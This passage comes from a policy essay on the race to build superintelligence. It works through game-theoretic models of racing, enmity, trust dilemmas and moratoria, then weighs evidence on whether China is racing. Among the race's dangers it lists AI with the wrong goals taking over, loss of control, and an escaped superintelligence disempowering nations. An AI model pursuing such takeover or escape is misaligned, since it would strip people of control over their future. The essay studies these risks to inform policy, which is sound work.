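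Majority consent also has problems. Young children can't give it, and neither can future generations, who have the most to lose from extinction. If the majority votes to wait, some people who would have taken the gamble will die during the delay. Unlike an experimental drug, which a doctor can give to one dying patient, a superintelligence can't be launched only for those who want it, so one side has to give way. When opinion is divided, this favors waiting, because people who wait can change their minds a year later and people who launch may not be able to, though the option to launch in a year is of little use to someone with six months to live.

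Amodei's proposed law would let the American government block a dangerous model. This would at least give elected officials some control over a decision that company heads now mostly make alone. But Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and everyone else would bear the same risk without having voted for those officials.

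## Whether racing pays when everyone wants the prize

A developer that can choose its own date has good reason to wait if waiting makes AI much safer, however large the prize is. A rival complicates the choice. Suppose that while you wait, the rival has a chance r of building first, and that a world in which it does is worth a fraction u of the prize to you. As before, p is the risk of disaster now, q is the risk later, and d is the share of the prize lost to delay. Building now is worth 1 − p, and waiting is worth

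(1 − r)(1 − q)(1 − d) + ru

If p is 20%, q is 10%, d is 5% and r is 10%, building now scores 0.80. Waiting scores 0.77 if the rival getting there first is worth nothing to you, so racing is better. If that outcome is worth half the prize to you, waiting scores 0.82 and is the better choice. The size of the prize cancels out again, and the answer depends on how much you fear the rival getting there first.

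| Worth to you of the rival building first (u) | Highest chance of that at which waiting is still better |
| --- | --- |
| −1 (as bad as winning would be good) | 3% |
| 0 (as bad as everyone dying) | 6% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 35% |
| 0.8 | Any chance |

The last row applies if a rival building in a hurry also runs a 20% risk of disaster, and you would be just as happy with its success as with your own. Then u is 0.8, and you have no reason to hurry. In this example, the case for racing depends entirely on how much worse it would be for the rival to win safely than for you to win. This difference is called enmity.

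The formula favors racing by treating whoever builds now as certain to finish first. If racing only cuts the rival's chance from 10% to 5%, and u is 0, racing scores 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and waiting becomes slightly better. The formula also treats r as fixed, although a rival that sees you hurry may hurry too. A model that accounts for this has to let both sides choose.

### When every team chooses how careful to be

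*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams, each with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides who wins when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by reducing its safety when µ is small.

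A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Even between bitter enemies, e may be less than 1. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

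The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

**Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own.** All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

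s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a limit of 1. Weak teams take risks because they would lose if they were careful, while strong teams can be careful and still have a chance of winning.

**Everyone knows everyone's capability.** The strongest team always wins, but it has to be reckless enough to discourage the runner-up. Let ∆ be the gap in capability between them. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − ∆, and that would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It stops trying when these are equal, which happens at

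s = ∆/e

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6. Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, which matters to anyone who hopes to make AI safe by getting further ahead.

The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from the model in several cases.

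| Teams | Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a higher µ. Adding teams usually increases it, except when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. For example, if µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams gamble, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

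The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to gamble than one that has learned it is behind. When enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, because a leader that sees it is well ahead may relax. When enmity or µ is high, knowing everyone's capability tends to be more dangerous, because the two leading teams can see when they are close.

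This result is a poor argument against letting inspectors into AI companies. In the model, the harmful information is about capability, but inspectors would also report on safety, which might reassure a rival. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. Still, if an inspection revealed that two countries were nearly level, both could speed up.

The model leaves out two possibilities that matter a great deal to the dispute over AI. No team in it can decide against building, so somebody always builds, and the model can't be used to judge whether a moratorium would hold. It also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, even a team without rivals could cause a disaster.

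### Whether both sides would rather stop

People who think the race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. A treaty has to punish cheating enough to deter it in a prisoner's dilemma, while in a trust dilemma it mostly has to give each side good evidence that the other is complying.

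Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence is in a trust dilemma. They borrow two assumptions from advocates of racing: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. A state that wants to win has to overcome three dangers.

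The first is war, because a rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A rival that is racing already understands the stakes, and huge data centers are hard to hide, so ignorance and secrecy are unlikely to prevent an attack. The rival might hold off if it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. If the rival's spies can steal the AI, racing gains little, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

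The second danger is loss of control. Gradual progress would let other states keep up or step in, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very suddenly. Sudden improvement would also leave researchers the least time to learn how to control it. The third danger is that the few people in charge of such an AI would have a decisive advantage over their own country too, and might overthrow the democracy they had set out to protect.

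An advocate of racing could reply that a rival may not understand the stakes until later. Racing would then make sense, because the project might be finished before anyone thought of attacking it. This is probably the best plan for someone who accepts both assumptions, but it requires its supporters to keep quiet, and they have been publishing essays about it since 2024.

One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows how racing could be rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it considers that as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build. But if inspections could bring the chance of China building it below 10%, the same government would stop.

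Even imperfect inspections can be enough to make holding back worthwhile. In one illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If these numbers are taken literally, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the other has a better than one in nine chance of doing the same. The threshold is so low because the example makes mutual restraint five times as good as racing alone, which an advocate of racing would deny.

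Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from RAND, work out when each side is right. Two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one with fewer precautions. Exactly one of them builds AGI first and gets A, while the other gets B. If either hurries, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances, but a country at the normal pace has only a chance x of beating one that hurries. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

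(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that keeps to a normal pace beats one that hurries 30% of the time. Hurrying then raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the harm from the added danger is less than 16, both countries hurry whatever the other does. If it is more, both would keep to the normal pace if they trusted each other, but once both are hurrying, neither gains by slowing down alone.

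That second outcome arises partly because the model treats the danger as equally great whether one country hurries or both do. Once one hurries, the other can too without making things any worse. In reality, two reckless projects are probably more dangerous than one, which would give each country some reason to be careful even if the other wasn't.

In another version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If c is 10 in the example above, hurrying has a net benefit of 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a given round, the countries can keep to the normal pace as long as it earns each of them about 0.7 more per round than hurrying alone would. If the chance is 50%, the normal pace has to earn each of them 6 more. Cooperation is therefore easier to start while AGI seems far away, and recent progress in AI has made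 it seem closer every year. A later RAND paper by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends this kind of model to risks that accumulate along the way, such as misuse and the spread of AI to more countries, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

A philosophy teacher's blog post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, reaches a simpler condition by allowing both sides to choose not to build. It replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that AI can't be controlled like nuclear weapons. Ash wrote that a country can own a bomb without using it, but building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that held back would have no way to retaliate. He concluded that stopping makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

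In the post's model, winning is worth W, doom costs D, and if nobody builds, nothing changes. When the other side has stopped, building alone is a bad bet if the chance of doom is above

W/(W + D)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, roughly Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, the race is a trust dilemma.

How bad losing is doesn't appear in this formula because nobody loses if nobody builds. But it does affect how much each side needs to trust the other. Suppose the chance of doom is 20%, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. A country should then hold back if it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing is no worse than the present, 29% is enough.

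RAND's formula includes the loser's payoff because in that model somebody always builds AGI. It therefore suits proposals for a slowdown, after which someone will still win, so each side has to care a great deal about what happens to the loser. The other model suits proposals for a moratorium, where each side has to care more about whether the other is cheating.

One commenter on the post objected that a leader might value winning about as much as they feared doom, because superintelligence could let them live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. The threshold for that leader would be near 50%. In this case the promise of abundance makes the race harder to stop, because it raises W for the people who believe in it most.

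### Costs that the winner also pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also start by granting their opponents' assumptions. These are that AGI is possible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who that is, and that others are racing. They then list five ways in which AGI could bring catastrophe:

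- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- Somebody uses an obedient AI to seize power.
- A rival starts a war to prevent that.
- Rapid changes wear down one institution after another until society collapses.
- People gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back.

Advocates of racing tend to reply that better technical research will make AI safe. But an AI that does exactly what its owner wants removes only the first danger. Addressing the others requires laws, treaties and new habits, which take time no matter how advanced the technology is.

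Racing also makes the technical research less useful. A test that shows a system is dangerous helps only if the developer can stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Bostrom's plan to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause might avoid this, but a country in a race can't easily pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize their case by adjusting the payoffs to one side in four steps.

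| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They ask readers to look only at the order of the numbers. In the table's first three rows, racing is never worse than holding back, whatever the other side does. Only the last step, which adds the gains from cooperation, gives a country a positive reason to stop. A skeptic who thinks China and the United States will never cooperate can refuse to add those gains.

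I think the table makes their argument look weaker than it is, though. They subtract the danger of AI only when both sides race, but a country that races alone can also lose control of what it builds. If they had lowered the payoff for racing alone enough to reflect that, holding back together would have had the higher payoff even without any gains from cooperation.

This leaves open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, which many advocates of racing think is the case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do so. If the last row is taken literally, holding back is better than racing when the chance that the other side will also hold back is above one in three.

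*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper by the same two philosophers and Matthew Rendall, sorts the dangers of racing into three kinds: the United States might lose, it might provoke a war, or everyone might lose control of AI. The paper assumes that superintelligence could follow soon after AGI and that the first country to have it might gain global dominance.

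The paper is most useful on war. Inspectors can count missiles and planes but not AI capability, so two countries may enter a crisis each believing it is stronger. Cyberattacks add to the confusion, since a country may not know that its systems are already compromised. A country that is falling behind might also hand nuclear decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. According to the paper, however, leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it.

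The paper also responds to Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to build up a lead and use part of it to work on safety. His plan depends on the American government seeing safety as an important goal, and the paper finds little sign that the Trump administration does.

The risk of losing can be a reason to race faster as well as a reason not to race. It counts against racing only if losing a race is worse than never starting one, for instance because the race pushed the rival to build something it would otherwise have left alone. On the risk of war, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* considers whether the uncertain years before AGI are more dangerous than the race itself. If they are, getting through them quickly might be safer, and Sarah Kreps argues in one chapter that speeding up could improve stability. The triple-risk paper offers no model or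 probabilities to settle this.

Katja Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* compares the AI race to several cities rushing to haul wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies get hold of such a treasure. Nobody knows whether a horse contains treasure or enemy soldiers. A city has no reason to want the biggest horse in its own square just because other cities are pulling theirs in.

The comparison assumes that the prize might attack its owner. Soldiers hidden in a neighbor's horse would mostly threaten the neighbor, but an AI that escaped in one country could harm every country. Leaving your own horse outside therefore wouldn't protect you unless you also persuaded your neighbors to leave theirs, or at least to look inside first. The comparison shows why winning the race could be worthless, but losing could still be dangerous, because a neighbor that got the treasure might use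 it to buy an army.

### When self-interest favors a moratorium

A country's position in the race also affects whether it would agree to stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that either race, with a 15% risk of disaster if they win, or pause, with none. Pausing makes a country slower, but one of them still finishes first in the end. Four things determine what they do: how far ahead the leader is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how bad a disaster would be, and how uncertain everyone is about the technology. The model has four possible results:

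- **Safe harmony:** both pause, whatever the other does.
- **Trust:** both pause if each expects the other to, and both race otherwise.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the follower races to overtake it.
- **Preemption:** both race.

When the countries are level, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low, the outcome depends on the harm from a disaster, measured on a scale where a safe win is 1 and a total loss is 0. By the paper's formulas, both countries race if that harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 both pause regardless. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the limits fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because countries are less tempted to sprint when they can't be sure it will bring a win.

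A bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause, but it makes the follower harder to persuade unless the leader offers something in return. When the countries are level, each will join a mutual pause if the loss from disaster is at least 1.6. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both pause, the follower joins only if the loss is at least 2.8, and at 88% the threshold rises to 3.6. The follower expects to lose if both pause, so it gives up little by gambling on a race. This is a problem for the plan of getting well ahead of China and then negotiating, which both Aschenbrenner and Amodei have favored.

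The paper assumes that neither country can race in secret while pretending to pause, and critics can fairly object that this leaves out the hardest part of a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues treat verification as a separate problem. They also assume that the losing country stops once the winner has built superintelligence, though the loser might carry on and cause another disaster.

They believe governments are coming to see disaster as more harmful. They cite expert statements, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. This is decent evidence about experts and the public but weaker evidence about the people who would sign a treaty. In September 2026, as the triple-risk paper notes, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to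 the model's winner-takes-all case.

The papers against racing are also not fully independent of each other. Leonard Dung helped to write three of them, and two of the moratorium paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The formulas are easy to check regardless of who wrote them, but the papers' agreement about how bad a disaster would be, or how likely cooperation is, counts for less than it would if their authors were unconnected.

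### How sharing the prize lowers enmity

If a country expects a share of the prize when its rival wins, it has less to fear from losing. In the example that opened this section, waiting becomes better than racing once u passes about 0.31. If the rival runs a 20% risk of disaster, this means the rival's success would have to give the country about 38% of what its own victory would have brought, so waiting can be better even if the shares are unequal.

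Sharing the prize also reduces what the winner has to gain. In the RAND example, coming first was worth 100 and coming second 20, so hurrying gained 16. If the winner gives 20 to the loser, the payoffs become 80 and 40. The gap falls from 80 to 40, and hurrying gains only 8. In the moratorium model, the reluctant follower would pause only if disaster meant a loss of at least 3.6. If the loser keeps half the prize, that threshold falls to 1.3.

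These models treat the prize as a single quantity, but countries can share medicines and money, not military superiority. A rival's promise of a cure for cancer won't make a government that fears an attack feel much safer, so a useful offer also has to cover security. Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists value a balance in which each side remains vulnerable to the other. An American promise to leave China's nuclear deterrent alone might therefore lower enmity more than a share of the profits would.

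Such a promise is hard to believe. A country with a decisive advantage no longer needs anything from the loser, so it could break its word with little consequence. A leader who made a public pledge would lose some credibility by breaking it, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival is more likely to start a preventive war if it can't trust the leader not to dominate it later.

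An offer is therefore more credible if the recipient gets something before anyone has won, and could keep it if the giver changed its mind. A country that pays in regular installments shows each time that it still means to pay. Publishing the formula of a new drug is better still, because nobody can take it back. Free use of an American AI model is a weaker guarantee, because the company could cut off access overnight.

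The gifts that are hardest to take back can also be the most dangerous to give. Advanced chips given to China would stay there if relations soured, but they would also help China catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, safety equals the lead divided by the enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.4, enmity is 1, and the leader gives away enough technology to halve its lead. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If enmity falls only to 0.6, safety drops to 0.33, so the gift makes a disaster more likely.

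A joint project, which Armstrong and colleagues also suggest, avoids this problem because partners have no lead over each other to protect. Each would have its own people in the project, so it could see whether the other was keeping the agreement. But the partners would have to trust each other with their best technology from the start, and enemies in a close race are the least likely to do that.

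Inspections can support an agreement to share, but they may reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think countries could reduce this problem by separating the data centers that train the most advanced AI from those that run military systems. They also argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024, when they wrote it. The leading companies now train general models that they sell to everyone and keep stronger ones to themselves, so an inspector would have to work out what a model can do as well as where it is.

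Methods for keeping AI under control may be the easiest thing to share, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The triple-risk paper compares them to the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States told the Soviet Union about these locks during the Cold War. Sharing control methods also lets a country show good intentions without giving up much of its lead.

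Sharing methods that make AI safer would also make racing less frightening. Take a country that thinks doom would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. It will join a moratorium it trusts if the chance of doom is 20%, but not if better methods have cut the chance to 5%. Two such countries might then build AI that neither would have built at the higher risk. That is still a large improvement if they were going to race anyway, since the risk falls from 20% to 5%. But if they were about to agree to stop, sharing the methods would leave them less safe, so it would make sense to negotiate limits on building at the same time.

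## Whether China is racing for the same prize

Opponents of an American slowdown usually assume that China is trying to build superintelligence first, and that it would carry on if the United States slowed. Either could be true without the other. China might care mostly about factories and robots and still refuse to hold back its AI companies, or it might badly want superintelligence but stop if it could check that the Americans had stopped too.

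### The case that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race narratives, concludes in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He doesn't deny that the two countries compete over AI, but he argues that a race needs two competitors trying to win, and he sees only one side describing the contest that way. He calls the fiction dangerous because Beijing might come to believe it and start racing.

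Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close. These advisers thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. This is useful evidence, but it predates the AI discoveries of 2026, which may have changed some of those advisers' minds.

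Other analysts have reached similar conclusions. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a common view that the two countries disagree about what makes AI valuable, with American companies pursuing AGI and China pursuing applications it can use soon. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical integration (robots, cars and phones). Some of this agreement comes from analysts quoting each other. Transformer, for example, relies on both Ó hÉigeartaigh's research and the Brookings analysis.

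### What Beijing has told its officials to do

China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. Its goal is to bring AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, but promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests wide use more than a machine that outthinks everybody.

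VandeHei connects the emphasis on adoption to China's problems at home. The population has shrunk for four years in a row, and an aging country can use robots to staff its factories. In *The intelligent economy* (2026), published in late November, the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, gives driverless mining trucks and robotic arms as examples of the economy it hopes for. Earlier, in the same newspaper, the state planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, the internet and electricity, which gives a country most of its benefit even if another country had it first.

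Ministries and provinces take instructions from these plans, so the plans are better evidence of priorities than a speech to foreigners. But the Five-Year Plan also devotes a chapter to computing power, and data centers that spread AI through industry could later help train a superintelligence. Transformer reports that the government has so far made no concerted move to centralize the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require.

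### Evidence of larger ambitions

CSET, the Georgetown University research center, agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but says the country has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. China backs several approaches: large models like the American ones, AI that imitates the brain, links between brains and computers, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Many leading Chinese scientists expect embodied AI to reach an early form of AGI first. If they are right, putting learning robots in factories would serve both industrial policy and the pursuit of AGI, making it hard to tell which goal Beijing has in mind.

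President Xi Jinping has also wanted China to lead in AI for some time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes his order at a study session in October 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". VandeHei says both governments believe the country with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades, though he cites no Chinese document for this.

Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive gave a speech under the words "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", and the company's shares soared, according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI model development, told officials and investors in March that she expected "self-evolution" to dominate the field in the coming year.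 Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

Anyone who discounts Sam Altman's talk of AGI as a sales pitch should discount Alibaba's too, since it also pleased investors. The sums in China are also much smaller. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while the four largest American cloud companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. But a company can get closer to superintelligence without believing in it. If self-training makes models cheaper to improve, companies will adopt it to save money, which could lead to the same runaway progress American companies hope for.

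The Chinese military does describe a race. *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (roughly, "Strive to Be First on the Track of Intelligent Warfare", 2026), a commentary on the armed forces' news site 中国军网, compares preparing for such warfare to a quiz question that goes to whoever hits the buzzer first. It warns that an army that is half a beat slow will hardly get another chance to overtake.

It describes a race for drones, sensors, quantum technology and faster command, and doesn't mention superintelligence. Much of the commentary is again about adoption, complaining that some units have new equipment but still plan battles from old habits, and that without shared data and trained people the equipment is just a set of "technological ornaments". These complaints give Americans a good reason to worry about how quickly their own army uses AI, but they are little evidence of what would happen if American companies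 trained new models more slowly.

### Whether China could be hiding a project

A government that wanted to build superintelligence first would have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Openness would invite tighter chip controls and perhaps the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect such projects to attract. Public plans therefore can't rule out a secret one.

But a secret project would still need chips, electricity and researchers, and foreigners can look for all three. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a government-led AGI project have a division that tracks Chinese progress by following the power use of data centers, chip smuggling, and the most important people and organizations in Chinese AI. The triple-risk paper finds that neither country yet shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. There are some signs of caution, such as China telling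 its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Yet Chinese companies keep publishing their methods and giving away many of their best models, which would be surprising if China were racing in secret.

Expecting concealment can also lead people to race against a rival that isn't racing. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near having one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns against repeating that mistake, and notes that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI before. If people take China's silence as proof of a secret project and its boasting as proof of an open one, no evidence could show them that China isn't racing.

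### How far behind China is

Most of the experts VandeHei talks to put China about half a year behind, though he admits that nobody can measure the gap reliably. Most leading Chinese models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, are free to download, so the gap between downloadable and closed models is another rough guide. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that this gap has averaged four months since January 2026. In October, Epoch estimated a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

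*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind when the test questions are public, but eight to ten months behind when they are private. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles something new.

These figures also leave out models that companies haven't released. Suppose an American company finishes a model and releases it five months later. Three months after that release, a Chinese company releases an equally good model that it finished one month earlier. The public gap is three months, but the Chinese company was 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 months behind. American companies have stronger models in reserve, so the true gap is probably wider than the public one. It could be narrower if a Chinese company were holding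 back something better than Kimi.

Public rankings could mislead people during a slowdown. If American companies held their models back longer for testing, the gap between released American and Chinese models would shrink even though Chinese companies had gained no ground. Opponents of the slowdown could then cite the rankings as proof that it was handing China the lead.

A model can also be months behind and still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, they publish the code for the fix before users receive the update. GLM 5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser.

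### How much China depends on American chips and models

Chinese companies have less computing power than their American competitors, and Brookings expects this to continue unless export controls change or China's own chips improve greatly. The shortage has pushed Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently. One method, quantization, stores the numbers inside a model less precisely. Alibaba's version can halve the memory a model needs without making it noticeably worse.

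Chinese companies have also had help from American models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported distillation of their systems (training another model on their outputs), and Anthropic named DeepSeek among the companies responsible. Brookings thinks this explains only part of China's success, because Chinese companies publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognize. Nobody outside the companies can say how large that part is, so it is unclear how much an American slowdown would also slow China. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese companies to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence.

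Beijing's response to Nvidia's H200 chip may be the best evidence of its priorities. When Washington relaxed its export controls to allow sales of the chip to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought the winner would take everything, would presumably have bought all the chips it could get. Beijing chose long-term self-sufficiency, which makes sense if it expects a long contest or fears that Washington will cut off the supply again. The triple-risk paper similarly argues that the United States would hardly sell its rival such chips if it believed everything depended on winning.

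### How the slowdown proposals sound in Beijing

Even if China isn't racing for superintelligence, it hasn't offered to slow down. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, writes that just before Xi visited the White House in September, the official Chinese attitude was that Americans were welcome to slow down if they feared their AI would escape. China had no plans to do the same, partly because AI that improves itself without human direction didn't yet seem close there. Rapley thinks the United States is running a sprint and China a marathon.

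Alvin Graylin, the technology executive who wrote the Asia Society critique of Washington's AI strategy, rejects the claim that China would keep going and win if the United States slowed. He calls it "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Nobody has tested either view, because the United States has not slowed down.

Like the commerce ministry, Chinese commentators mostly saw Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to contain China. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) interviewed experts who saw no real difference between Amodei and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had ruled out a moratorium. They said both men wanted to keep China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, predicted that no company would slow down because "they all want others to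 slow down while they keep running."

The Global Times chooses experts who agree with the government, so the article shows what Beijing wants people to hear, not necessarily what its leaders think in private. But its interpretation is plausible, since Amodei asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay. When an American proposes both restraint and tighter controls, China will probably notice mainly the controls.

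If the Chinese think slowdown talk is a trick, more talk won't change their minds, but a slowdown they could verify might, and it would prove Ma's prediction wrong. The United States would have to give up part of its lead, which is why a slowdown would be convincing and also why Amodei hesitates to go first. A smaller offer might leave out chips and deal only with loss of control, so that China could accept it without accepting its place behind the United States.

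China has some interest in such an offer. VandeHei wrote in September that the government worried about AI turning against the regime, not about AI ending humanity. In November, however, an article in *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals in conflict with people's and threatens human survival. jacquesthibs reports that the China scholar Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest such language in an outlet this authoritative, but adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. The article didn't call for slowing down.

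Xi asked at the 2026 World AI Conference how people should live with machines once the machines begin to think. *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026; roughly, "Close the Digital Divide and Spread the Benefits of AI"), an essay in the newspaper Guangming Daily, quotes his question. The essay calls on the world to guard against loss of control, but it is mostly about getting networks, data and training to poorer countries. An American offer that also covered those might be better received than one about safety alone.

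China also has a selfish reason to care whether American AI is safe. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that a superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower China too, which would be no better for China than American domination. China should therefore welcome an American slowdown. But it would benefit from that slowdown even if it didn't slow down itself, so the United States can't count on it to do the same.

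### What would show a race

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing papers about nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on an atomic bomb. Similar clues could show whether China has begun to race for superintelligence.

| Where to look | Signs of a race | Signs that there is none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | The state moves chips from many companies into one or two projects | Chips stay spread across companies and provinces |
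| Foreign chips | Beijing drops its import limits and buys all it can | It keeps protecting its own chipmakers |
| Publications | The best models and leading researchers disappear from view | Companies keep releasing models and methods |
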